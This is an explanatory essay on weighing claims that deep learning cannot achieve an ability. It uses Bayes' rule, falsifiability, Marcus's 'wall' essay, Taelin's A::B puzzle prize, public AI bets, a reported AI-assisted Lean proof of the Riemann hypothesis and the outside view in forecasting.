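# How to weigh a new claim that deep learning cannot achieve some ability

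## What exactly is being claimed when someone says deep learning cannot do something?

A limit claim is a statement that deep learning, or some class of systems built with it, cannot achieve a stated ability. People have made such claims for about as long as neural networks have existed. In 1969 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks were highly limited, and they doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Later critics have said that deep learning will never understand language, reason, plan or make discoveries. Anyone who meets a new limit claim has to decide how far to believe it before it has been shown to be right or wrong. The first difficulty is usually the wording, since a phrase like "cannot reason" has many possible meanings, some of them probably true of current systems and some almost certainly false.

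### Deep learning, language models and agents

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it on examples instead of writing out rules. The software is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Engineers call this gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the network can label photographs or transcribe speech.

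A language model is a deep network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes by adding one likely word after another. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, made such models famous. Developers now add further training that rewards a model for results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes one result of this training, the "reasoning" models that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. These models work through a hard problem step by step on an internal scratchpad before they respond.

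An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a test of some code. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text, and the model responds with another command. Because most of the loop is conventional programming, people disagree about whether an agent's success counts as a success for deep learning.

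### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

Probability here means how strongly a person expects a claim to be true, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging someone's calibration therefore requires many claims.

Odds express the same belief as a ratio. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* to 1 − *p*, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Odds are convenient because they make Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, a single multiplication:

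new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a person gives a 20% probability to the claim that no AI system will do a certain task by 2030. A new model then tries the task and fails. The person thinks this failure was 90% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false, so the ratio is 3. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. But perhaps early models fail at most things, and the failure was 80% likely even if the claim is false. Then the ratio is only 1.125, and the probability rises to 22%.

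Both likelihoods depend on what the claim is, so a person can't estimate them before deciding whether a model with a calculator counts and how many errors make a failure.

### The five parts of a limit claim

A complete claim that deep learning cannot do something specifies a class of systems, an ability, a standard of success, the conditions under which the system works, and a time horizon. Most published claims leave the reader to infer at least one of these. A case from November 2026 shows how much each can matter.

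That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread. Many mathematicians thought it the most important open problem in their subject. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Suppose somebody had said in 2025 that deep learning could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. That sounds as definite as a limit claim could be, but was it false?

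The meaning of the claim depends first on which class of systems it covers. The narrowest class is a bare network that answers from its weights alone. A wider one includes language models with tools, and the widest includes any system with a part trained by gradient descent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of deep learning, pointed out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that the proof relied on Lean, which he classes as symbolic AI. It also relied, he noted, on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. The proof therefore refutes the claim that language models with tools cannot do such work, but not the same claim about bare networks.

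The conditions include cost, data and human help. Marcus stressed the human help, noting that Alpöge guided the process for months and arguing that current AI could not have proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone. In Alpöge's own account, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces at length, he chose the setting in which to look for a proof, and Claude then "far outpaced" him "near the finish line". The proof therefore refutes the claim that deep learning cannot prove the hypothesis with an expert's guidance, but not the claim that it cannot do so without that guidance.

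In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede set a standard of success under which a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. A file that only a machine can check does not meet that standard. There was no readable version either. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The Lean community's checks did confirm that the proof meets a different standard, truth.

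The ability in question can also shift, for example from proving a famous theorem to doing original research in any field. Marcus argued that the methods rely on formal checking, which is straightforward in mathematics but hard to get in medicine or business.

Claims also differ in their time horizon. "Not yet", "not by 2030" and "never" are three different claims, and speakers easily switch between them. Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had put an AI proof of the hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and at around 2035 just before the announcement, though some forecasters there may not have updated their forecasts. In the summer of 2026, the claim that AI would not prove it that year would have looked safe.

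A single success makes a limit claim false, so anything that allows more possible successes (a wider class of systems, a laxer standard, more help, a later date) can lower the claim's probability but never raise it. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain limit is permanent, and otherwise expects a 10% chance of success in each year that the task remains undone. The probability that no system does it within four years is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 76%. Within twenty years it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9²⁰, or about 39%, and for "never" it is 30%. The same beliefs about the technology therefore make the claim probable over four years but improbable over twenty.

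### A wall with two readings

The most argued-over limit claim of recent years comes from Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. It mainly disputed the scaling argument. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improved in a regular way as they grew and were trained on more data, and many people inferred that further growth would bring much better AI. Marcus answered that the measures that improved, such as word-prediction accuracy, did not capture genuine comprehension. He added that the "scaling laws" were observed regularities that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns.

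As evidence, he cited a story that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3, in which somebody pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. He also cited a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a system built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of 3 to 1. As a remedy, he proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on codes that stand for things, as in algebra or ordinary programs.

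Marcus has since reassessed his essay several times. Two years later, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he explained that it had been about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough. He went through it line by line and marked most of it "still true". He left other lines open, including his doubt that deep learning would one day do everything, and said he would slightly soften the title. Early in 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he said the key claim was that merely adding data and computing power to existing language models would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He judged that largely borne out, but admitted that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might work. In December 2025, he wrote in *"Scale Is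 All You Need" is dead* that the idea had failed and that researchers were finally coming to agree.

Critics take the "wall" in the title of Marcus's essay literally, as something that stops progress. Lovely counts three occasions since 2022, beginning with that essay, when commentators announced that AI had hit a wall. He observes that on almost any measure of capability the curve "has stayed steady and steep". In his view, each technique improves and then levels off, but researchers move on to the next and overall capability keeps rising.

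The two sides agree on many of the facts. They differ in how they fill in the parts that the essay left open:

| Part | The 2022 text | Marcus's later reading | The critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of systems | "Deep learning"; in places, larger versions of GPT-3 | Language models with nothing added except data and computing power | Deep learning as a field, new training methods included |
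| Ability | Comprehension, reasoning, trustworthy AI | General intelligence | Continued gains in what models can do |
| Standard of success | No test or score | Reliable answers, without inventions or errors of reasoning | Rising results on measures of capability |
| Conditions | None stated | No symbolic parts or other new techniques | Whatever developers choose to use |
| Time horizon | "May already", "perhaps"; no date | Open-ended | The years just after 2022 |

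As a result, Lovely and Marcus interpret reasoning models differently. Lovely sees them as the next in a series of methods that sustain progress, and so as evidence against a wall. Marcus sees them as evidence that scaling alone was not enough, since developers had to add something new. He also counts them partly as hybrids, because the Chinese company DeepSeek used explicit rules to check answers when it trained its model R1. But DeepSeek used those rules during training, and the finished model is still a network of weights. Whether R1 counts as "deep learning" therefore depends on the definition, and further experiments on the model would not settle it.

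The same thing happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Marcus praised it in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* and counted it as support for his own side because its core includes a conventional program of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points. Claude Code is a success for systems built with deep learning if the class being judged includes agents, but it is hardly evidence either way about pure networks.

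If the essay forecast that progress through deep learning would soon stall, the forecast was wrong. Marcus has some defense because he wrote "may" and "perhaps", which are compatible with any outcome, but these hedges also prevent him from claiming credit. He has reason to complain about some paraphrases. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he objected that the blogger Scott Alexander had described him as saying that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI to be a dead end.

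The narrow reading has good support in the text, which directly attacks the scaling argument, and it has held up better. But it was also the easier claim to get right. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted a version of it within months. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, he and Browning agreed that scaling up would not by itself give human-like intelligence, and said the real dispute was whether engineers must build symbol manipulation in or a network can learn it. Marcus, in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, called LeCun's openness to symbols, learned or otherwise, "a monumental concession". He is right that many people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had put great faith in scale. However, developers changed their methods before anyone could find out what pure scaling would eventually yield. The record therefore supports the claim that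 scaling alone had not produced general intelligence by 2025, but not the claim that it never will.

### Sorting claims by type and by support

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a scheme that helps to explain why the two camps talked past each other. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types:

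- Timelines and outcomes give dates for milestones.
- Scenarios are conditional: if certain circumstances arise, certain results will follow.
- Plans are conditional on a decision: if somebody carries out this programme, it will reach its goal.
- Issues and metastatements cover problems facing some or all approaches to AI, along with statements about the field as a whole. Claims of sheer impossibility belong here.

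Many claims about limits don't fall under the last heading, although at first they all seem to. On the narrow reading, Marcus was denying that scaling up language models would lead to general intelligence. His critics took him to be predicting that progress would slow. Good results from a different approach are evidence against that prediction, but not against the narrower claim.

The scheme also covers the grounds for believing the claim, which the five parts omit. Armstrong and colleagues list six methods of prediction: causal models, non-causal models such as extrapolated trends, the outside view (an estimate drawn from how similar past cases turned out), philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Two people may assert the same limit in the same words, one from a theorem about networks and the other from long experience of watching them fail, and these grounds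 need different checks. Armstrong and colleagues found that predictions from explicit models were better than those based on intuition alone, although they concede that their tools provide only weak evidence of quality.

For the time horizon, they also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes reliably from labour and money, and project managers can often estimate well how long it will take. Insight needs an unexpected idea, so its date is much harder to predict. In 2014 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight. A claim that deep learning won't achieve something before a certain date should have wide error bars in both directions if achieving it needs a new idea.

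Two of their working rules apply to disputes like the one over the wall. One is to judge the prediction as its author wrote it at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a paper for the RAND Corporation. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade, but he also suggested, wrongly, that computers might be close to their limits. Dreyfus later said that he had never called AI's goals impossible. Armstrong and colleagues discount that later statement because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit on progress. By the same rule, the Nautilus text of March 2022 should count for more than Marcus's later summaries or his opponents' paraphrases.

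The other rule is to extract the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, without weakening arguments one likes or inflating those one dislikes. The result is often more modest than the original. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines could never be minds, based on Gödel's theorem, which concerns true statements that a formal system cannot prove. The only testable claim in his argument is that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI, and the argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. Similarly, Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, but a program could still outperform any human in every situation that a human will ever meet.

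## What result would show the claim to be false?

Even a precisely worded claim can be untestable. A reader should therefore ask the claimant to name, in advance, an observable result that would show the claim to be false. If the claimant offers none, the reader can propose one and ask whether the claimant would accept it as a refutation.

### Claims that fit every outcome

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. As a young man in Vienna in 1919, he noticed that followers of the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler could explain any behaviour. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, the second that he dared to attempt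 a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, gave a figure for how far the Sun should bend starlight. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse that same year, and a clearly different figure would have counted against the theory.

A claim about AI can, like Adler's theory, be made to fit any result. Suppose a critic holds that language models don't really reason. If a model fails a puzzle, the critic takes the failure as proof, and if it solves one, the critic says it must have seen something similar in training. Either explanation may be right in a given case, but if the critic counts no result as evidence against the claim, the puzzles can't test it.

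Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a person gives this claim a probability of 40%, and expects models to fail a new test with probability 95% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises the claim's probability to 51%. The same figures also determine the effect of a success, which has probability 5% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1/8, and it lowers the claim's probability to 8%. Before the test, the person expects a failure with probability 74% and a success with probability 26%, and the average of the two possible new probabilities, weighted by these chances, is exactly 40%.

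Now suppose the person would go up to 51% after a failure but stay at 40% after a success. The average is then about 48%, so the person expects the test to strengthen the belief before anyone has run it, which is incoherent. A failure can count in favour of the claim only if a success would count against it.

Popper required a testable claim to rule some outcome out, but under Bayes' rule it only has to make the outcome less likely. "Deep learning may be approaching a limit" rules nothing out, but it becomes testable once its author says, for example, that a certain score next year is 20% likely if the claim is true and 70% likely if it is false.

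### Saving a claim by redefining its terms

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, studied how people respond to counterexamples. In his *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in the 1960s, pupils in an imaginary classroom discuss Euler's theorem that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2 for any polyhedron. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Someone then presents a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

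One pupil replies that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron and tightens the definition to exclude it, a move Lakatos called monster-barring. The theorem survives every counterexample, but "polyhedron" gradually comes to mean "solid for which the theorem holds". Other pupils look for the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and add it to the theorem as a condition. Their theorem applies to fewer solids, but they know which solids it covers and why.

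It is at least as easy to narrow the definitions of "reasoning" and "understanding" as that of "polyhedron". If someone says that models cannot reason, and then decides after each success that the task didn't need real reasoning, they have made the claim true by definition. The claim then can't be used to predict what models will be able to do.

In later work on science, Lakatos accepted that researchers always protect their central ideas by adjusting the assumptions around them. He called an adjustment progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if it only explains away what has already happened.

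### What a refuting result has to specify

A usable refuting result settles six things before the test.

- The task. Two strangers who read the description should set the same test. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem of an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. He defined "hardest" as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of topics.
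- The pass mark. Luck should not be enough to reach it. A system that is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring at least 9 out of 10, but only a 5% chance of scoring at least 45 out of 50. The number of entrants matters too. If twenty teams each enter such a system in the longer test, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.
- The permitted help. This includes tools, worked examples, extra training, expert guidance and money.
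- The judge. A program or an outsider is better than either party.
- The deadline. No number of failures can prove "no system will ever do this" or refute "some system will do this one day". With a date, either side can lose.
- The concession. The claimant should say beforehand what a pass would change. Christiano and his opponent, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out publicly how they would update.

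### The A::B challenge

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted what he called a simple puzzle that "GPTs will NEVER solve". A forecasting market, *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, reproduces his post. Taelin thought most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute. He took the failures of existing models as proof that they could not reason outside their training data and would never develop new science.

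Taelin used "GPTs" to mean language models built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Nearly all language models used it when he made the claim. In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, he argued that this design prevented models of any size from carrying out long symbolic manipulations, and therefore from doing the long reasoning that hard theorems require. He expected other kinds of AI to solve the puzzle eventually.

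The puzzle has four tokens, A#, #A, B# and #B, which stand in a row. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the solver rewrites them. Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, gives the rules:

- A# #A disappears.
- B# #B disappears.
- A# #B becomes #B A#.
- B# #A becomes #A B#.

In other words, facing tokens cancel if their letters match and change places if they don't. The original post asked for the result of a row of seven tokens. Here is the solution by hand, with the next pair to be rewritten in parentheses:

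```
A#  B# (B#  #A) B#  #A  #B
A# (B#  #A) B#  B#  #A  #B
(A# #A) B#  B#  B#  #A  #B
B#  B# (B#  #A) #B
B#  B#  #A (B#  #B)
B# (B#  #A)
(B# #A) B#
#A  B#  B#
```

No # signs face each other in the last line, so it is the answer. The order of the steps makes no difference.

Many readers took this seven-token row to be the challenge. Taelin said he had meant it only as an example, apologized, and called his original statement "absolutely wrong", because GPTs could obviously solve rows of seven. There are only 4⁷, or 16,384, such rows, and he pointed out that a prompt could include all the answers. He therefore set the challenge at random rows of twelve tokens, of which there are nearly 17 million. These rows take six steps to solve on average and 36 at most.

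He offered $10,000 for a prompt that would make a model solve at least 45 out of 50. Entrants could use any public transformer model and a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads). The model could write up to 32,000 tokens of working in a single answer. It could not run code, search the internet or be trained further on the problem. Entries closed on 10 April, and each entrant had to post a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt beforehand, which committed them to its text without revealing it.

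Someone posting as futuristfrog won well before the deadline. According to the newsletter item *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, success rates rose from 10% to over 90% within 48 hours. Other accounts from the time give 24 hours. The two figures may have different starting points, since Taelin posted the puzzle before he offered the prize.

Taelin announced that the challenge had been beaten, published the winning prompt and offered a second prize of $2,500 for the cheapest solution. Its winner solved the test set with Claude 3 for $2.76. Another entrant reported 11 correct answers out of 12 from a March 2023 version of GPT-4. So when Taelin wrote "never", a model that could do the task with a better prompt had already existed for a year.

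The win refuted the claim about twelve tokens. It also weakened the architectural reason behind it, because better instructions should not have been enough if the design made the problem intractable at any scale. But Taelin had already said that a win would not show that GPTs could solve the problem in general, and that no GPT would ever solve it with twenty tokens without running code. He deserves some credit for saying this beforehand, but he attached no prize, pass mark or date to the twenty-token claim, which made it much harder to refute than the first.

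### Two bets

Scott Alexander's bet on image generation shows why the judge matters. In 2022 he and a reader called Vitor disagreed about whether image models would soon be able to draw scenes with several specified details, such as a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its beak. They wrote down five scenes and gave the AI ten attempts at each. Under the terms given in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander would win if at least one image was right in every detail for three of the five scenes. The loser would pay $100, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

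Three months into the three-year bet, Alexander announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen. His commenters objected. Edwin Chen, of the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional labellers look at the images, and they judged that the AI had failed. Alexander withdrew his announcement. He won in 2025 with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

These terms test whether a model can ever get a scene right, which is much easier than getting it right reliably. A model that gets one image in five right has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten attempts. If it does equally well on every scene, it has a 99% chance of meeting the bet's terms. Marcus also pointed out in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that developers can train on publicly known examples, which makes them a poor test of broad ability. Another commenter tried variants of Marcus's published examples.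 The model drew the arrangement of blocks correctly, but made many errors with a woman writing left-handed and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. Random instances, like Taelin's, largely avoid the problem of training on the test.

Marcus has a bet of his own, with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. It is the most ambitious of these attempts to define a refuting result. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and ask whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by that date:

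| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a novel; write biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | With little or no human help, write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

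The two men choose the judges together and give them broad discretion. A task counts if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Ten unrelated systems would not qualify, though some tailoring is acceptable. Under a later clarification, the last task requires AI to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of them correctly. Both men also agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

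If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore comes out ahead on average only if AI has more than a 10 in 11 (91%) chance of success. Marcus comes out ahead if the chance of failure is more than 1 in 11, so his acceptance of the bet reveals little about his confidence, as both men warn. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

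The bet has about a year left to run. Three of the ten tasks are the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, so AI must achieve at least one of these to reach eight. Brundage would lose even if AI achieved all seven of the others. Eight successes would therefore be strong evidence against a general limit, but seven successes would be only weak evidence for one.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a result named in advance

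People had long used the Riemann hypothesis as an informal test, though nobody had a formal bet on it with such terms. There was already a $1 million prize for a proof. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that in September of that year Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day do so.

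Häggström had also meant to cite a 2019 post by Alexander, but when he looked it up, he found that it was about P versus NP, a different open problem. Memories of predictions are unreliable, so showing that a result refutes one requires a written record of what was predicted.

The task was fixed long before the proof appeared, because the Mathlib library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge could not word the statement to suit his proof. The criteria for accepting the proof were also set in advance. On 12 November, eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it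 relies on a bug in Lean.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matched Mathlib's, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. The separate checkers matter because, as Aaronson notes, bugs in Lean have in the past allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to never accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

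But nobody had agreed how much human help the AI could have, whether people had to be able to understand the proof, or what a sceptic would concede. The replies focused on these points.

Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" on 22 November. To support his point about human help, he quoted the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that Alpöge had made all the right choices at the right time. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little outside chess. He also called the proof inelegant because it was 250,000 pages long, but that figure turned out to be Alpöge's joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages.

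De Toffoli and Duede object to the proof itself. They argue that a mathematician who follows an ordinary proof has reasons to believe the theorem that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, anyone can check the argument on their own. This is why they require a proof to be intelligible.

### When a standard may fairly change

Both replies add conditions that are not in Buzzard's four questions, but that does not make them evasions. Every test is a proxy for the ability people care about, and passing it can reveal an unnoticed weakness in the test. For example, if an image model succeeds because its developers trained it on the five published scenes, its critics are right to ask for new scenes.

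A fair correction rests on a reason that would have been just as good if the result had gone the other way. The best evidence for this is a dated statement of the reason from before the result. A fair correction also weakens the support that earlier failures gave the claim. Suppose a person gives a limit claim a 50% chance of being true and thinks that a model would pass a test 60% of the time if the claim is false, and never if it is true. A failure then raises the claim's probability to 71%. Later the person learns that the answers may have leaked, so that a model could pass 30% of the time even if the claim is true. A pass would now lower the probability only to 33% instead of refuting the claim. But a failure would raise it only to 64%, so a person who has already counted a failure on this test must lower their estimate from 71% to 64%. Somebody who finds the flaw only when a model passes,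 and still counts all the earlier failures in full, is evading the result. The claimant should also concede the old version of the claim and name a result that would refute the new one.

Taelin's move from seven tokens to twelve meets these conditions. The possible rows of seven tokens are few enough to list, and that is true whoever wins. He also admitted that his first statement was wrong and staked $10,000 on the second.

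Marcus's point about human guidance holds up fairly well. Almost two years before the proof, his bet with Brundage required discoveries "with little or no human involvement". He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. But his statement that current AI could not have proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone is a new claim about what AI cannot do, and he names no result that would refute it. One candidate is a proof of a comparably famous conjecture from a single prompt, without expert steering. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relays Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of guidance and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from one prompt each. Those problems were less famous, but the results make it harder to argue that AI needs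 an expert's guidance for new mathematics in general.

The standard De Toffoli and Duede defend is older than the proof, although their magazine's introduction calls it a "radical new definition". In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole argument. In July 2026 Fortune still said great proofs can take months of explaining before experts trust them.

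An old standard can still be the wrong one for a particular claim. Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem as proved, and De Toffoli and Duede grant that many people regard formal proofs as the gold standard. Someone who said in 2025 that AI would not prove the Riemann hypothesis would normally have meant that AI would not establish that it is true, and that prediction failed. De Toffoli and Duede's argument supports a separate claim, that AI has not yet explained to mathematicians why the hypothesis is true. A readable proof that number theorists could teach to their students would refute that claim. Alpöge expects the proof to be simplified rapidly, while Aaronson thinks people will probably take years to distil the ideas.

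### Are the testable tasks the easy ones?

A deeper objection to all of these tests is that a good refuting result needs a definite task and a reliable check, which are also what developers need to improve a model. If a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, developers can train a model on millions of attempts, and the model can try many approaches and discard the failures. Models may therefore pass tests that are easy to specify long before they have the ability those tests stand for. Marcus's point about formal checking is one case of this argument.

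Yudkowsky agrees with Marcus about much of this. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", but he thinks this includes improving AI itself, so he is far more worried than Marcus. Both would therefore treat the proof as strong evidence about tasks whose results can be reliably checked, and neither argues that it settles the question for other tasks.

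If an AI company announces whichever famous problems its models solve, the list may consist of problems that were unusually easy for AI. Yudkowsky notes that it was reasonable to suspect this of earlier results but not of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had chosen it beforehand. A critic can still say that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, whom Häggström quotes, accepts the point but replies that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too.

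The objection limits what passing a test can show. Suppose somebody claims that deep learning will never do original research, and then a system passes a sharply defined test in mathematics. If the claim covers all fields and the test really required original research, one success refutes it. If the claim is about medicine or business, the success only lowers its probability. The reduction is smaller if the success would have been likely even with a real limit in those fields, and someone who thinks mathematics is a special case will think it quite likely.

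A result can also refute a claim about an ability that has no automatic check. People who say that models fail at open-ended work have some way of recognizing the failures. Marcus recognized GPT-3's failure with the grape juice by reading the story, and Surge's labellers recognized Imagen's by looking at the pictures. The same readers and labellers could recognize a success. For a claim about medical research, a panel could compare research plans from doctors and from a model without knowing which were which, and the claimant could say beforehand how often the panel would have to prefer the model's plans to refute the claim. Such a test takes more work than running a Lean file, and the judges may disagree. But if no panel could recognize a success, it is hard to see how the claimant can be sure that models fail.

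## Which past claims should the new one be compared with?

Once a limit claim is clearly worded and a reader knows what result would refute it, the reader can ask how often similar claims have turned out to be false. The answer gives a first estimate of how likely the new claim is to be false, before anyone has studied it in detail. Psychologists have found that people tend to neglect such estimates even when they know the relevant history. But the estimate depends on which past claims the reader considers similar, and a different choice can make a probable claim seem improbable.

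### The outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was leading a team writing a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the team would need to finish a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had given up, and that the ones that he knew of that had finished had taken seven to ten years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the rest.

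*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the story to distinguish two ways of forecasting. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as the team's plan and its progress so far. The outside view ignores those details and uses the statistics of a class of similar cases. The team members were experts in the logic of forecasting, and according to the 1993 text (reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*), none of them questioned the relevance of Fox's figures. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

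In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the close match "surely a fluke" and makes a more modest case for the outside view. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, you raise the guess. The base rate is the starting point, and you adjust the estimate for the details of the case.

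Kahneman and Lovallo later turned the idea into a procedure for planners, which the Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes. The planner collects a sample of similar projects, works out the distribution of their costs or durations, and compares the new project with it. For a limit claim, the equivalent is to collect similar claims and count how many had failed after a given time. Taking an inside view would instead mean examining the model's errors, training and design.

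### What the experiments found

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later, the students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. Even assuming that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 48.6 days. But the students who predicted longer times generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77. Forecasts made from the inside view therefore ranked the students well but underestimated how long they would take. Similarly, a critic of AI might judge correctly which abilities are hardest but be badly wrong about when AI will achieve them.

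In another of the studies, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete an hour-long computer assignment. A control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first described how they had done on similar assignments. This made almost no difference, as they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

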